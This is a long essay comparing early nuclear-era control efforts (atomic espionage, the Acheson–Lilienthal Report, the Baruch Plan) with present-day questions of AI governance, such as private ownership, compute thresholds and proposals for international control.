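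Soviet intelligence was gathering atomic secrets before the Manhattan Project properly began. In September 1941 John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister, sent Moscow a summary of the MAUD report, at about the time American scientists first learned what was in it. In 1943 agents reported that a reactor could run on natural uranium and would produce plutonium, both of which Soviet physicists had missed. In 1945 David Greenglass, a machinist at Los Alamos, and Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who worked there, supplied details of the implosion bomb. Fewer than one in a thousand of the project's staff were spies, but Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet programme, noted in 1944 that his latest batch of documents ran to about 3,000 pages, and a later Soviet estimate put the total at 10,000.

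Most of the people who passed bomb secrets to the Soviet Union acted from conviction, and recruiters found that appeals to the good of the world worked better than money. The Soviet Union was then an American ally, openly receiving weapons and industrial information under the Lend-Lease programme. Soviet officials called the stolen papers "Super Lend-Lease" and flew them out through the airfield used for Lend-Lease shipments.

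The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was a replica of the one dropped on Nagasaki (Fortune, 2023). Historians disagree about how much time the spies had saved. Ord reports a common estimate of one to two years. David Holloway, whose *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) is a standard history of the Soviet programme, thinks Soviet scientists could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without stolen information, which implies that the spies saved two or three years. Michael Gordin, in *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009), doubts that the stolen information saved much time, because Soviet scientists checked everything so laboriously, though he accepts that it spared them a lot of uncertainty. But the spies probably saved at least a year, because checking a design is usually easier than inventing one and the reports of 1943 corrected an error that had made reactors look out of reach.

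The government also disclosed a good deal about the bomb. Groves knew that his scientists would scatter after the war and that some would talk, so he commissioned the physicist Henry Smyth to write a public account of the project. It came out on 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. The Smyth Report described isotope separation, reactors and the making of plutonium, but left out implosion and some other technical details. Groves wanted the report to make clear what could be discussed publicly, so that anyone who went beyond it could be prosecuted.

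The first version contained a sentence about reactor poisoning, in which the by-products of fission absorb neutrons and can shut a reactor down. The editors noticed the sentence and removed it from the second version, but the deletion backfired. Soviet readers compared the two versions sentence by sentence, found the omission, and understood that the problem mattered.

Ord thinks the report was of little use to the Soviets, who already knew much of its contents and mainly used it to confirm what their spies had told them. Gordin sides more with its critics at the time, who feared that the general outline of the American programme was itself a valuable secret. The two views are compatible, because only a few trusted people could see the stolen papers, while Moscow could give a published book to thousands of engineers without exposing its agents.

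### Ord's argument about AI safety

Ord concludes from the spying that AI safety research has to go on alongside the rest of development. Some people had suggested that a developer should make AI more powerful first and work on safety and control just before reaching general intelligence. Ord argues that even a group as secure as Los Alamos would probably have its key ideas stolen within two months to two years of each breakthrough, so its rivals would be close behind when the time came to pause. He adds a table, based on one of Bostrom's, of the dates at which five powers acquired atomic technologies. The version here gives the dates as years behind the United States.

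| Technology | United States | Soviet Union | Britain | France | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | 1945 | 4 | 7 | 15 | 19 |
| Fusion bomb | 1952 | 1 | 5 | 16 | 15 |
| Intercontinental missile | 1959 | 1 | 9 | 26 | 12 |

Some of these entries are debatable. The Soviet fusion test of 1953 got most of its power from fission, and using the "true" fusion bomb of 1955 instead would make the lag three years. Britain bought its missiles from the United States. The missile dates also don't show that the Soviet Union flew an intercontinental missile in August 1957, before any American one had succeeded.

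The top row does not fit Ord's argument well. Fuchs delivered a very detailed description of the implosion bomb in October 1945, and the Soviet test came almost four years later. Soviet scientists had the design but still needed uranium, reactors and chemical works to make plutonium, so the leak of ideas fell far short of eliminating the American lead.

What thieves gain from an AI laboratory depends on what they take. Copying a model's weights would be like stealing a finished bomb, because the thief needs only enough chips to run the model. Someone who learns a training method still needs a great deal of compute to use it. Stolen ideas are worth less if progress comes mainly from running known methods on a larger scale than if it comes from a few insights that fit on a page. Much of a leading laboratory's knowledge is also its researchers' judgement about what to try next, which is hard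 to write down.

Ord's conclusion holds despite these objections, because a developer that postpones safety work is relying on a lead whose length it cannot know. Groves, for example, could not accurately judge the American lead in 1945 because he did not know that Fuchs was a spy.

Spying can also make a race more dangerous. In a mathematical model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), teams take the greatest risks when they are hostile to one another, know about one another's progress and are nearly level. Espionage increases hostility, reveals progress and helps teams that are behind catch up. Whether a closer race is more dangerous is disputed, since a team that is far behind may cut corners because it has no other hope of winning. It is harder to dispute that spying increases hostility. In February 1946 news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, which had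 received samples of enriched uranium from the British physicist Alan Nunn May. The scandal helped to tighten the secrecy clauses of the Atomic Energy Act. It broke while a committee of American officials was working on a plan for international control, which it finished that March.

Secrets leak from companies for other reasons. A corporate spy usually risks dismissal or a lawsuit, while an atomic spy risked execution, so money tempts people more in a company. Abdul Qadeer Khan, the metallurgist who later led Pakistan's enrichment programme, learned about centrifuges in the 1970s while working for a contractor to a civilian enrichment company in the Netherlands, where security was light.

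### The difference that early authors stressed

Zaidi and Dafoe list the role of the private sector first among the differences between nuclear technology and AI. States controlled and paid for nuclear technology in its first decades, whereas companies develop most AI and will probably keep advancing it whatever governments do. They also list three related differences. Knowledge of AI is international and largely public. AI is already worth a great deal of money, while in the 1940s nobody knew what atomic energy would be worth. Newcomers can also enter the field of AI more easily.

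The last of these has held up least well. It is still true for people who want to use AI, since anyone can download a capable model and adapt it. But the strongest models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and few others could afford to compete with them. Unlike in 1942, companies can now pay for projects of this size. In 2017 Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent, together spent $30 billion on research and development of all kinds, about as much as the whole Manhattan Project cost in 2016 dollars.

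Private ownership complicates arms control by adding parties who have to agree. In 1946 the American government could offer to give up the bomb because it owned it. It does not own the leading AI models, so a president making a similar offer would first have to bind the companies, which have obligations to shareholders and customers and could challenge restrictions in court. Inspectors would also have to deal with trade secrets as well as military ones. Some private interests were involved in 1946, and Baruch made a concession to mining companies, but no company had a bomb business to protect.

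The economic value of AI has a similar effect. Giving up atomic energy in 1946 meant giving up a weapon and the hope of cheap power, but a state that gave up advanced AI would lose products that its hospitals, banks and software companies already use, and voters would notice the loss.

### Leung on states, firms and researchers

The fullest early treatment of this difference is Jade Leung's doctoral thesis, *Who will govern artificial intelligence?* (2019). Leung, then at GovAI, looked for earlier technologies that were important to national security, worth a lot of money, and useful across many sectors. Nuclear technology scored high on the first two criteria and low on the third, so Leung set it aside and studied aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography in the United States. For each technology, Leung traced the roles of the state, firms and researchers from early research to a mature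 industry, and examined what each group wanted, what resources it had and what constrained it.

Leung describes a long decline in the government's position. During the Second World War defence grew from about 3% of the American economy to about 40%, and the state was both funder and chief customer. American military research made up a third of all research and development spending in the OECD, a group of rich industrial countries, in 1960, but only a seventh by 1990. By 1980 American companies were spending more on research than their government, and the state has increasingly had to buy from an industry it once directed.

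Even so, Leung did not expect AI companies to escape control, and made three predictions:

1. The government would treat AI as a matter of national security and restrict its spread, above all through export controls, though these would work poorly on software, as they had with cryptography.
2. Companies would split into those that refused defence work on ethical grounds and those that took it.
3. Researchers would lose influence as companies grew.

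Leung's view that the state could do without any particular company, as long as another was willing, went against the mood of the time. In 2018 more than 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google let its contract lapse. But Leung pointed out that the defence start-up Anduril then began working on Maven, and that staff protests at Amazon and Microsoft over their government contracts had changed nothing.

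The first prediction has come true in a way that fits the theory, since the most important American controls restrict chips, which are much easier to stop at a border than software. Leung also warned that a method based on common historical patterns cannot predict exceptions, and that AI might be an exception in which companies are unusually dominant.

### Nationalise, commandeer or restrict

Private development of AI weakens the nuclear analogy less than it first appears, because a government can gain control of a technology without inventing it. GovAI's *AI Policy Levers* ranks ten policy tools available to the American government under existing law by how likely it is to use each one for national security. Research funding comes first, followed by limits on foreign investment and then export controls. The Defense Production Act is eighth, and the "born secret" doctrine, the most direct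 descendant of the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, is last.

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, early in the Korean War, to give the government access to private industry's output. It allows the president to make companies accept government orders and fill them ahead of others. *A DPA for the 21st Century*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, treats the law as one of the most important potential tools for governing AI, because AI depends on inputs such as hardware, data and talent that the government could secure or direct. It also calls for the law to be updated. The power to have government orders filled first falls far short of the power to take over an AI model, and the courts have limited what a president can do without Congress. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped Truman from seizing the country's steel mills because Congress had not authorised it.

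Outright nationalisation would be harder still. In 1942 there was no atomic industry to take over. Private investors have since put more than a trillion dollars into AI, and the Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes. Many of the researchers whose knowledge makes the companies valuable could also leave. The government is more likely to increase its control gradually, through security rules, contracts and a say over which models companies release. Even if each step looked modest, together they could leave the companies private mostly in name.

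The contrast between state bombs and private AI is stronger in the United States than in China. Leung notes that after publishing a national AI plan in 2017, the Chinese government chose several companies as "national champions" to lead the use of AI. The Chinese government could probably make its companies keep an international agreement more easily than the US government could, and other countries would find it harder to believe that a Chinese company was acting on its own. But Chinese companies still differ from state laboratories because they compete with one another, sell abroad and publish model weights, none of which Kurchatov's institute could do.

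### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Events in 2026 have tested these replies. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions. According to Claw Times, which summarises an investigation by The Atlantic, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act and reportedly suggested that it would let him take the company's technology on whatever terms the government wanted. The same account describes options for controlling the leading companies, from full nationalisation to regulation as public utilities. GovAI had ranked the Act eighth of ten, so the threat to use it, though short of actual use, came sooner than the list would suggest.

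The Pentagon also declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one in September, and the company asked the full court to rehear the case in October (The Next Web, October 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (November 2026), in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In August, a court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's statements.

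The two measures are contradictory, because invoking the Defense Production Act implies that the country cannot do without a product, while a supply-chain designation implies that the same product is too dangerous to buy. A government that owned the technology would need neither measure. Groves could have dismissed a contractor who tried to set conditions on the use of the bomb, and the government would have kept the plant. Anthropic, by contrast, kept its models after setting conditions on their use and taking the government to court.

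The case also differs from Leung's account of how companies come to refuse defence work. At Google in 2018, employees forced a reluctant management to withdraw, whereas Anthropic's limits were the company's own position. But the case fits the larger argument that a state can put heavy pressure on a company without owning it. The judges who upheld the designation treated a developer's continuing control over its product as a reason for suspicion. Private control of AI in the United States depends partly on what courts and Congress will allow.

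Some Americans want to go further and copy the Manhattan Project. In its 2024 report to Congress, the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, an advisory body, recommended a programme on that model to reach artificial general intelligence first. It proposed long-term government contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and priority for their supplies. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which links the national laboratories' computers and data for scientific research with AI, and compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. Both plans involve private companies, but Groves relied on contractors just as heavily. The larger difference is that neither plan would stop companies from owning the models they build, whereas the 1946 Act barred them from owning plutonium.

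## The Acheson–Lilienthal Report

The Acheson–Lilienthal Report was the most detailed American plan for international control of atomic energy. The board of consultants that wrote it for the State Department set out to design a system of inspection, but decided that inspection would fail. It proposed instead that all fissile material be owned jointly, with no government owning any individually. Less than five months later, the Atomic Energy Act of August 1946 made the American government the owner of all fissile material in the country.

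### Earlier proposals

Niels Bohr argued for international control in a memorandum to Roosevelt in July 1944, a year before the first bomb test. He expected an arms race after the war, and wanted the United States to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and start negotiating. He thought control would require a complete exchange of information, cooperation among scientists and some guarantee of common security. As Zaidi and Dafoe point out, Bohr gave no specifics about inspection, raw materials or what would happen to existing bombs and plants.

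Two months later Vannevar Bush and a fellow science administrator, James Conant, advised Secretary of War Henry Stimson in a memo that other countries could catch up within four years. They also thought the United States could not monopolise the world's raw materials. They wanted it to share its scientific knowledge, keep only manufacturing and military details secret, and support inspections by an international organisation. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb just under five years after the memo, so their forecast was much closer than that of General Groves, who from late 1945 usually predicted twenty years.

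In November 1945 the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada publicly committed to seeking international control, and Bush wrote a plan to reach it in stages. A UN agency would first spread scientific information and give scientists access to basic research abroad. UN inspections would follow, while countries gradually exchanged information about raw materials and plants, and eventually about the most secret practical methods. The United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses only at the end. In December a State Department committee under Benjamin Cohen and Leo Pasvolsky loosened the plan so that a later stage could begin before an earlier one was complete. Secretary of State James Byrnes took this version to Moscow but left out key passages on the stages. This upset Truman, and Byrnes had to put them back. Stalin agreed to create the UNAEC.

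Byrnes needed a policy for the new commission and wanted to keep atomic diplomacy in his own department, away from Congress. On 7 January 1946 he appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, whose members included Bush, Conant and Groves. The committee gave the work to five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency. The others were Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos, and three executives from Monsanto, General Electric and New Jersey Bell Telephone. The consultants visited Oak Ridge and Los Alamos and worked on little else for more than seven weeks. At first they expected only to list options, but by 16 March they had agreed on a plan.

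### Why the consultants gave up on inspection

The earlier proposals that dealt with enforcement relied on inspection. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) objected that peaceful and military atomic work are the same for much of their course. A reactor that generates power can also make plutonium. If a treaty lets states run such reactors but forbids them to put the plutonium in bombs, lawful and unlawful reactors differ only in what their owners intend to do with the plutonium, and inspectors would have to detect that intention.

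The consultants described what inspection would involve. By one estimate, a single gaseous diffusion enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors to offer any real hope of preventing diversion. They would have to check people as well as meters, and track where scientists, and probably students, were working. They would pry into industrial secrets and offend people in the countries where they worked, Americans as much as anyone. Able people would not want such a dreary job. The inspectors would also fall behind the science, and they could not look for types of plant they did not know existed.

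Rivalry was a deeper problem, because states that ran their own plants would suspect one another of cheating, and the suspicion would give each a reason to cheat first. The consultants unanimously concluded that a ban enforced by inspection alone offered no prospect of security. They still thought inspection was vital, but wanted to make it much easier.

### The Atomic Development Authority

The consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations, which would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium and carry out every dangerous activity itself. States could not mine uranium for any purpose. In the consultants' words, "the mere fact of their mining or possessing it becomes illegal". An illegal mine would be a "red light" to other countries long before anyone could build a bomb. Inspectors would only have to find out whether an operation existed, which is far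 easier than finding out whether someone is abusing a lawful one.

The consultants hoped states would act in good faith, but they designed the plan's rules to expose any that didn't. Summerscales (2026), in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, a history published by Los Alamos, is therefore only half right to describe the plan as trust-based, in contrast to Baruch's sterner version. The consultants did leave open how other countries should respond once a state was exposed.

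The Authority would run only the dangerous activities. An activity was dangerous if it solved one of the three main problems in making a bomb: getting the raw material, turning it into fissile material, and turning that into a weapon. An activity was safe if it could not contribute to a weapon whatever its operator intended, or could do so only slowly and conspicuously.

| Activity | Who could do it | Reason |
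|---|---|---|
| Mining and refining uranium and thorium | The Authority | Supplies the raw material |
| Enrichment | The Authority | Makes bomb material |
| Running reactors that make plutonium, and extracting it | The Authority | Makes bomb material |
| Research on atomic explosives | The Authority | Leads directly to weapons |
| Using radioactive tracers in medicine and science | Anyone | No use in weapons |
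| Running small research reactors | States and private bodies, under licence | Too little material for a bomb |
| Running power reactors on "denatured" fuel | States and private bodies, under licence and some supervision | Two or three years' work to turn the fuel into a few bombs |

The Authority would lease fuel to the licensed reactors and send its own engineers to advise the operators. The consultants expected these visits to reveal more than formal inspections would. If the Authority suspected secret work elsewhere, it might ask an international court to request access. It would also do its own research, even on atomic explosives, because it had to learn about new ways to make a bomb before anyone else did. The consultants thought research would attract good staff, whereas an agency that only did policing would attract the sort of men who had enforced Prohibition.

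A token UN guard could not defend a plant against the country where it was located. The consultants therefore planned to spread plants and stockpiles among states in a "strategic balance". A government that seized the plants on its territory would alarm the others, which would have similar plants within their own borders. But the plan would also give several countries plants that they might otherwise have needed years to build. If the system collapsed, they would all be close to building a bomb. The consultants accepted this risk partly because they expected the American lead to shrink greatly within five to twenty years anyway.

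The United States would keep its advantage during the transition. The Authority would start with raw materials, and American factories could go on making bombs until a later stage that the consultants did not specify. Acheson's committee estimated that the information needed for the first discussions might shorten a capable rival's five-year bomb program by up to a year. The consultants also did not say whether the existing bombs would be destroyed or handed to the UN. Zaidi and Dafoe suspect that the consultants were vague on purpose, because each choice had vocal supporters.

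### Denatured fuel and other technical assumptions

The plan rested on physical facts that the consultants expected to hold for at least a decade or two. The most important was that nobody could make an atomic bomb without uranium, which is still true in practice. The consultants saw no prospect of reproducing the sun's fusion reactions on earth. The United States tested a fusion bomb only six years later, but a fusion bomb needs a fission bomb to set it off, so controlling uranium would have covered it too. However, according to Summerscales, prospectors had found so much uranium by the 1950s that controlling the mines was no longer workable.

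The consultants' weakest assumption concerned denatured fuel. Denaturing uranium-235 or plutonium means mixing in another isotope of the same element, so that a reactor can still burn the material but a bomb cannot readily use it. To remove the added isotope, a country would need time to build a separation plant like those at Oak Ridge, though smaller. The consultants relied on this delay when they classed licensed power stations as safe.

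The idea of denaturing caused confusion as soon as the report came out, and Groves called together twelve Manhattan Project scientists to clear it up. Two of them, Oppenheimer and Charles Thomas of Monsanto, had helped write the report. Their statement appears in the State Department's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), a press release of 9 April. They agreed that denaturing could not provide safety by itself. A country would probably need one to three years to build a separation plant and process enough material for a significant number of bombs. If it might already have such a plant, nobody should count on even one year. Some denatured materials could still explode, though much less powerfully.

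Zaidi and Dafoe call denaturing a misguided bet on a speculative technology, and think people could plausibly have seen this at the time. They are right about plutonium. Plutonium-240, the isotope used to denature it, makes a bomb less reliable and harder to design, but in 1962 the United States exploded a device made from plutonium then classed as reactor-grade. Their verdict is too harsh on uranium. Most nuclear power stations now use uranium with no more than about 5% uranium-235, which has to be enriched further before it can be used in a bomb. But this fuel still produces plutonium as the reactor runs. Denaturing can therefore delay the use of nuclear fuel in weapons, but cannot prevent it.

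Without reliable denaturing, the plan's division of reactors into safe and dangerous suffers most. The consultants had calculated that every kilowatt from a safe reactor would require about one from a dangerous reactor, where its fuel was made, so the Authority would generate roughly half of all atomic power. If denaturing was unreliable, the Authority would also have had to own or closely inspect the reactors producing nearly all the rest. The rule on mines did not depend on denaturing.

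### Radical plans and official policy

The first lesson Zaidi and Dafoe draw from the period is that plans that would normally look naive can become official policy. They think this is more likely when a technology is spectacularly disruptive and international politics is already in upheaval. No other weapon of the 1940s inspired proposals like these. In 1946 people feared atomic war, had just lived through a world war, and were used to seeing new international institutions. The report also had support from several groups, since Lilienthal was a New Deal liberal, Acheson had much of the State Department behind him, and Oppenheimer had the atomic scientists.

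Byrnes published the Acheson–Lilienthal plan solely as a basis for discussion. It became official policy only in the form that Baruch gave it, and by the middle of 1946 Truman had lost interest. The case is good evidence that a shock can get a radical plan written and taken seriously within months, but poor evidence that a government will carry one out. The atomic shock was also unusually vivid. As Zaidi and Dafoe note, the world had seen two cities destroyed before the negotiations began, while AI may do no such visible harm before governments have to decide what to do about it.

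The report also showed how control could rest on materials instead of knowledge. Summerscales quotes Wellerstein, who traces this approach to Oppenheimer's belief that international control needed some basis other than secrecy. The consultants expected atomic secrets to disappear eventually once uranium was under control, and thought this would make the world safer. People who want to govern AI through compute reason similarly, because anyone can copy an algorithm or a dataset, but very few companies can make an advanced chip.

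### An international monopoly over AI

The idea of joint ownership returned in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024), which compares four ways to govern military AI among states. A small club of AI powers could keep the technology from other states, much as the NPT is meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. States could accept limits that inspectors verify. One country could get so far ahead that it dominates the rest. Or an international body could hold a monopoly over the most advanced AI, an option modelled on the Acheson–Lilienthal plan. This body might control the supply of advanced chips, so that nobody could build the most powerful systems without it, though much of the programming and data analysis could stay in national or private hands.

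Much of the argument for this monopoly is the same one the consultants made against inspection. Emery-Xu and colleagues list the arms control treaties signed since 1868 and find no clear example of major powers accepting verified limits on the development of a powerful weapon that had no substitute. Under a monopoly, inspectors would only need to make sure that nobody else had enough chips, rather than examine each national training run to decide whether it was allowed. Pooled resources might also give the international body such a lead that rivals would see no point in trying to catch up.

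Unlike the original, the modern version allows for some secrecy. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the body might keep its training methods secret, which would make it harder for member states to check what it was doing. To stop any one state from capturing the body, they propose digital keys that would let a training run start only if the major powers agreed. They also suggest building the data centres where any major power could destroy them. That is probably a better safeguard for AI than spreading the centres among countries, as the consultants wanted to do with nuclear plants, because a government that seized a data centre might get a finished model, whereas it would still have to make a bomb after seizing an enrichment plant.

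Emery-Xu and colleagues accept that the monopoly would concentrate power dangerously and that poorer countries would be reluctant to trust it. They hope it would lack the physical means to dominate the world, just as an atomic agency would have had no way to deliver a warhead. This is not very reassuring, because an AI system that could break into other countries' computers would not need a physical means of delivery. They think the club modeled on the NPT is more feasible, but that it is too early to choose.

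### Dangerous activities in AI

The Authority depended on separating dangerous activities from safe ones, which is harder to do in AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues begin with Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small drug company in North Carolina that used AI to search for toxic molecules. Within hours it had found 40,000 candidates, many predicted to be far more toxic than the nerve agent VX. A search for poisons looks much like a search for medicines, and it does not need a giant data centre. To enforce a rule against it, inspectors would have to judge the user's purpose, which is what the consultants wanted to avoid.

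Training the most powerful models is the best candidate for a dangerous activity, since it takes an enormous number of chips. If an international body alone were allowed to train models above a certain amount of computation, a private training run of that size would be illegal whatever its purpose. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the 1946 report in support of such broad rules, which are easier to check than rules that sort good uses of computing from bad ones. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 used a threshold of 10²⁵ operations to impose extra duties on models, though it did not ban those above the threshold.

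Better algorithms would keep undermining any fixed threshold. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite figures showing that in computer vision, they halve the computation needed for a given result every six months. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today would take about a thousandth as many, 10²², in five years. The authority would have to keep lowering the threshold and would eventually be licensing ordinary business computing. A cheat could also use fewer chips for longer or divide the work among several sites. Bomb designers have also learned to use less fissile material, but every design still needs some.

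A threshold on training also does little about models that already exist, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. The nearest thing AI has to denaturing is training models to refuse dangerous requests, but someone who has the weights can often remove the refusals with a little further training. The scientists of 1946 thought that removing a denaturant would take years. Leasing is easier to apply to AI. A company that keeps a model's weights and sells access online can watch how customers use the model and cut them off, much as the Authority would have kept ownership of the fuel in licensed reactors.

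The consultants could also propose taking over the world's uranium because it had few commercial uses at the time. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that restricting chips would be difficult or impossible if national economies depended on the same chips as advanced AI. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) adds that tens of firms and countries are developing AI. Far fewer can train the strongest models, so joint ownership is more plausible for those models than for AI in general, if states act before the necessary computing becomes cheap.

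The consultants expected the line between safe and dangerous activities to change, and they wanted the Authority to do enough research to know when to move it. This part of the design suits AI well, because the line would move faster there. Several governments, including those of the United States, Britain and Japan, have set up national AI safety institutes. An institute that only tests what companies choose to show it, and does no advanced research of its own, will tend to learn about new dangers after the companies do.

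## The Baruch Plan and why it failed

The Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed a system of control and left the bargaining to others. Truman gave that job to Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier who had advised presidents of both parties, largely because Congress trusted him. Baruch became the American representative on the UNAEC on 18 March 1946, two days after the report's consultants agreed on their plan. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for a House committee, reports that the chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee promised to confirm him without a hearing. In return, Baruch assured the Senate committee in writing that the United States would disclose nothing without safeguards and agree to nothing without the consent of Congress.

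Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report. He chose his own advisers, mostly from business, and both Acheson's committee and the consultants declined to work under him. On 14 June, he presented a harsher plan than theirs to the UNAEC.

### What Baruch changed

Baruch kept the Atomic Development Authority and its control over dangerous activities. His main addition was punishment for violations. His speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), lists five offences, including possessing a bomb, illegally separating bomb material and seizing one of the Authority's plants. He wanted "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for these offences, which Zaidi and Dafoe think could include atomic attack.

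The consultants had estimated that a state that seized a plant would need about a year to build enough bombs to matter. They thought this gave other countries time to respond, if necessary by conventional war. Baruch also spoke of twelve months, or perhaps much less, but concluded that there would be no time for debate. He therefore proposed that no permanent member of the Security Council should be able to veto the punishment of atomic offences. This reversed Washington's earlier position. When the UN Charter was drawn up, the United States had insisted on the veto so that other countries could not send American troops into action.

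Baruch also softened the rules on mining. His delegation preferred to give the Authority the vaguer "dominion" over uranium and thorium mines rather than have it run them. Companies and governments could go on mining under the Authority's control, but it would own all the uranium and thorium they extracted.

Zaidi and Dafoe also count an early survey of Soviet resources among the features that made the plan hawkish. Baruch wanted the Authority to survey the world's uranium and thorium as one of its first tasks, but he took this from the consultants, who, as Wu shows, had made a survey the necessary first step. He added a blunter demand that the Authority's staff be free to enter and leave every country.

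Baruch also wanted to propose abolishing other weapons, but Byrnes stopped him. Wu suggests that Baruch insisted on harsh penalties partly to make up for this, though that is a guess about his motives. Byrnes's refusal did let the Soviet Union get the credit for general disarmament when it took up the cause that autumn.

### Gromyko's reply and the negotiations

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on 19 June with a plan that reversed the order of events. States would first sign a treaty banning the production and use of atomic weapons, and would destroy their existing bombs within three months of its taking effect. Only the United States had any to destroy. Each state would punish violators under its own laws. One UN committee would organise the exchange of scientific information, and another would study how to verify compliance. The veto would stay. Wu quotes the historian Joseph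 Nogee, who thought these proposals "constituted no plan at all" because Gromyko was deliberately vague about control.

In July Gromyko rejected the American proposals as a whole and in their separate parts. The United States tested atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll the same month, which probably made agreement harder. The negotiators then turned to a scientific committee, which reported in October that it saw no technical reason why control could not work. The Soviet member called this conclusion hypothetical because nearly all the information behind it came from the Americans.

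The Soviet position moved a little that autumn. David Holloway's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, published by the Wilson Center, traces the change through cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. On 12 October a physicist advising the Soviet delegation, Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, warned Molotov that Moscow seemed to oppose any verification. Later that month Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary. Molotov still attacked the Baruch Plan at the General Assembly as a device for keeping the American monopoly. This surprised American officials, who had found him conciliatory when he arrived in New York. But in November he asked Stalin for permission to propose permanent international control with special inspection bodies, and Stalin agreed within two days.

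The offer was more limited than it sounds, because the inspectors would have worked within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Holloway doubts that either man thought an agreement possible or even desirable. They wanted to deny the United States any political benefit from its monopoly, and they needed a coherent alternative to do that.

### The vote of December 1946

The plan came to a vote at the end of December. Ten countries voted in favour, none voted against, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Zaidi and Dafoe's overview places this vote in the Security Council, but Wu, Holloway and Williams (2005), in *The Quick and the Dead*, all correctly place it in the UNAEC. Twelve countries took part, and in 1946 the UNAEC had twelve members while the Security Council had only eleven.

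The two abstentions did not stop the UNAEC from approving a report to the Security Council, based largely on the American proposals. The Soviet Union could block the plan only in the Council, which in March 1947 sent the subject back to the UNAEC for more work. The Soviet Union cast its veto in the summer of 1948, against a resolution approving all of the UNAEC's reports. But everyone understood in 1946 that it would use its veto if needed, so Zaidi and Dafoe are justified in calling the abstentions an effective veto.

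Baruch resigned after the vote. The UNAEC wrote two more reports, and in its third it acknowledged that the talks had reached a stalemate. In autumn 1948 the General Assembly endorsed the majority's plan by 40 votes to 6, with 4 abstentions, but the resolution was not binding. The Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* includes a draft Soviet directive from that November, which rejects proposed production quotas unless states also ban atomic weapons. The UN suspended the talks a year later, after the first Soviet test.

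### The staging problem

The two governments had agreed in December 1945 that the UNAEC's work should proceed in stages, but they never agreed on their order. Baruch left the details for the Authority's charter. The table shows the likely sequence, reconstructed from his speech and the consultants' report.

| Step | What the United States gives up | What the Soviet Union gives up | Who gains if the process stops here |
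|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiation | Enough theory to explain its proposals | Very little | The Soviet Union, slightly |
| Survey of uranium and thorium | Details of its own deposits | The size and location of its deposits, and probably signs of how far its bomb programme has got | The United States, which still has its bombs and factories |
| The Authority takes over mines and plants | Control of its plants and much of its practical knowledge | Any plants it has, and its freedom to build a bomb | Unclear: the Soviet Union has learned a good deal, but the United States still has bombs |
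| Control is fully working | Its bombs and the right to make more | Nothing further | The Soviet Union, which has the larger army |

A staged agreement holds only if, after every step, each side would rather continue than stop and keep what it has gained. Baruch's sequence fails this test at the second step, because the United States could learn where Soviet uranium was, declare itself dissatisfied and leave with its monopoly intact. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto.

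Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, made the same objection in a letter to Truman in July 1946, which became public in September. Comparing the negotiations to a card game, Wallace wrote that the Soviet Union had only two cards, because the Americans did not know how far its atomic research had got or how much uranium and thorium it had. The United States held a stockpile of bombs, working factories, long-range bombers and bases across half the globe. Yet it was asking the Soviet Union to show both cards immediately, and only then would the United States decide whether to go on playing. Baruch complained that Wallace was undermining him, and Truman asked Wallace to leave the cabinet.

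The American position was weaker than Wallace knew. Zaidi and Dafoe put the stockpile at about seven bombs at the end of 1946, while a war plan from that January had assumed 196. The United States therefore also had something to hide, since an honest exchange of information would have exposed the shortage.

Gromyko's sequence fails the same test, but with the risk falling on the United States. The United States would destroy its bombs within three months, while the Soviet Union would give only a promise. The Soviet Union could then refuse every system of inspection and continue its secret programme. According to Wu, the Soviet side itself accepted that a first agreement banning the bomb would not guarantee a second one on control.

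Smaller steps might have helped. *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the bomb programme, describes the Baruch Plan as having the United States cut its arsenal a little after each stage of control. But Baruch proposed no such schedule, and said the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had once the whole system was working. Even a schedule of small cuts would have run into a difficulty, because the two sides' concessions weren't equally reversible. A country can replace a bomb it has destroyed, but it can't take back the location of a mine or factory once its rival knows it.

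### Transparency and security

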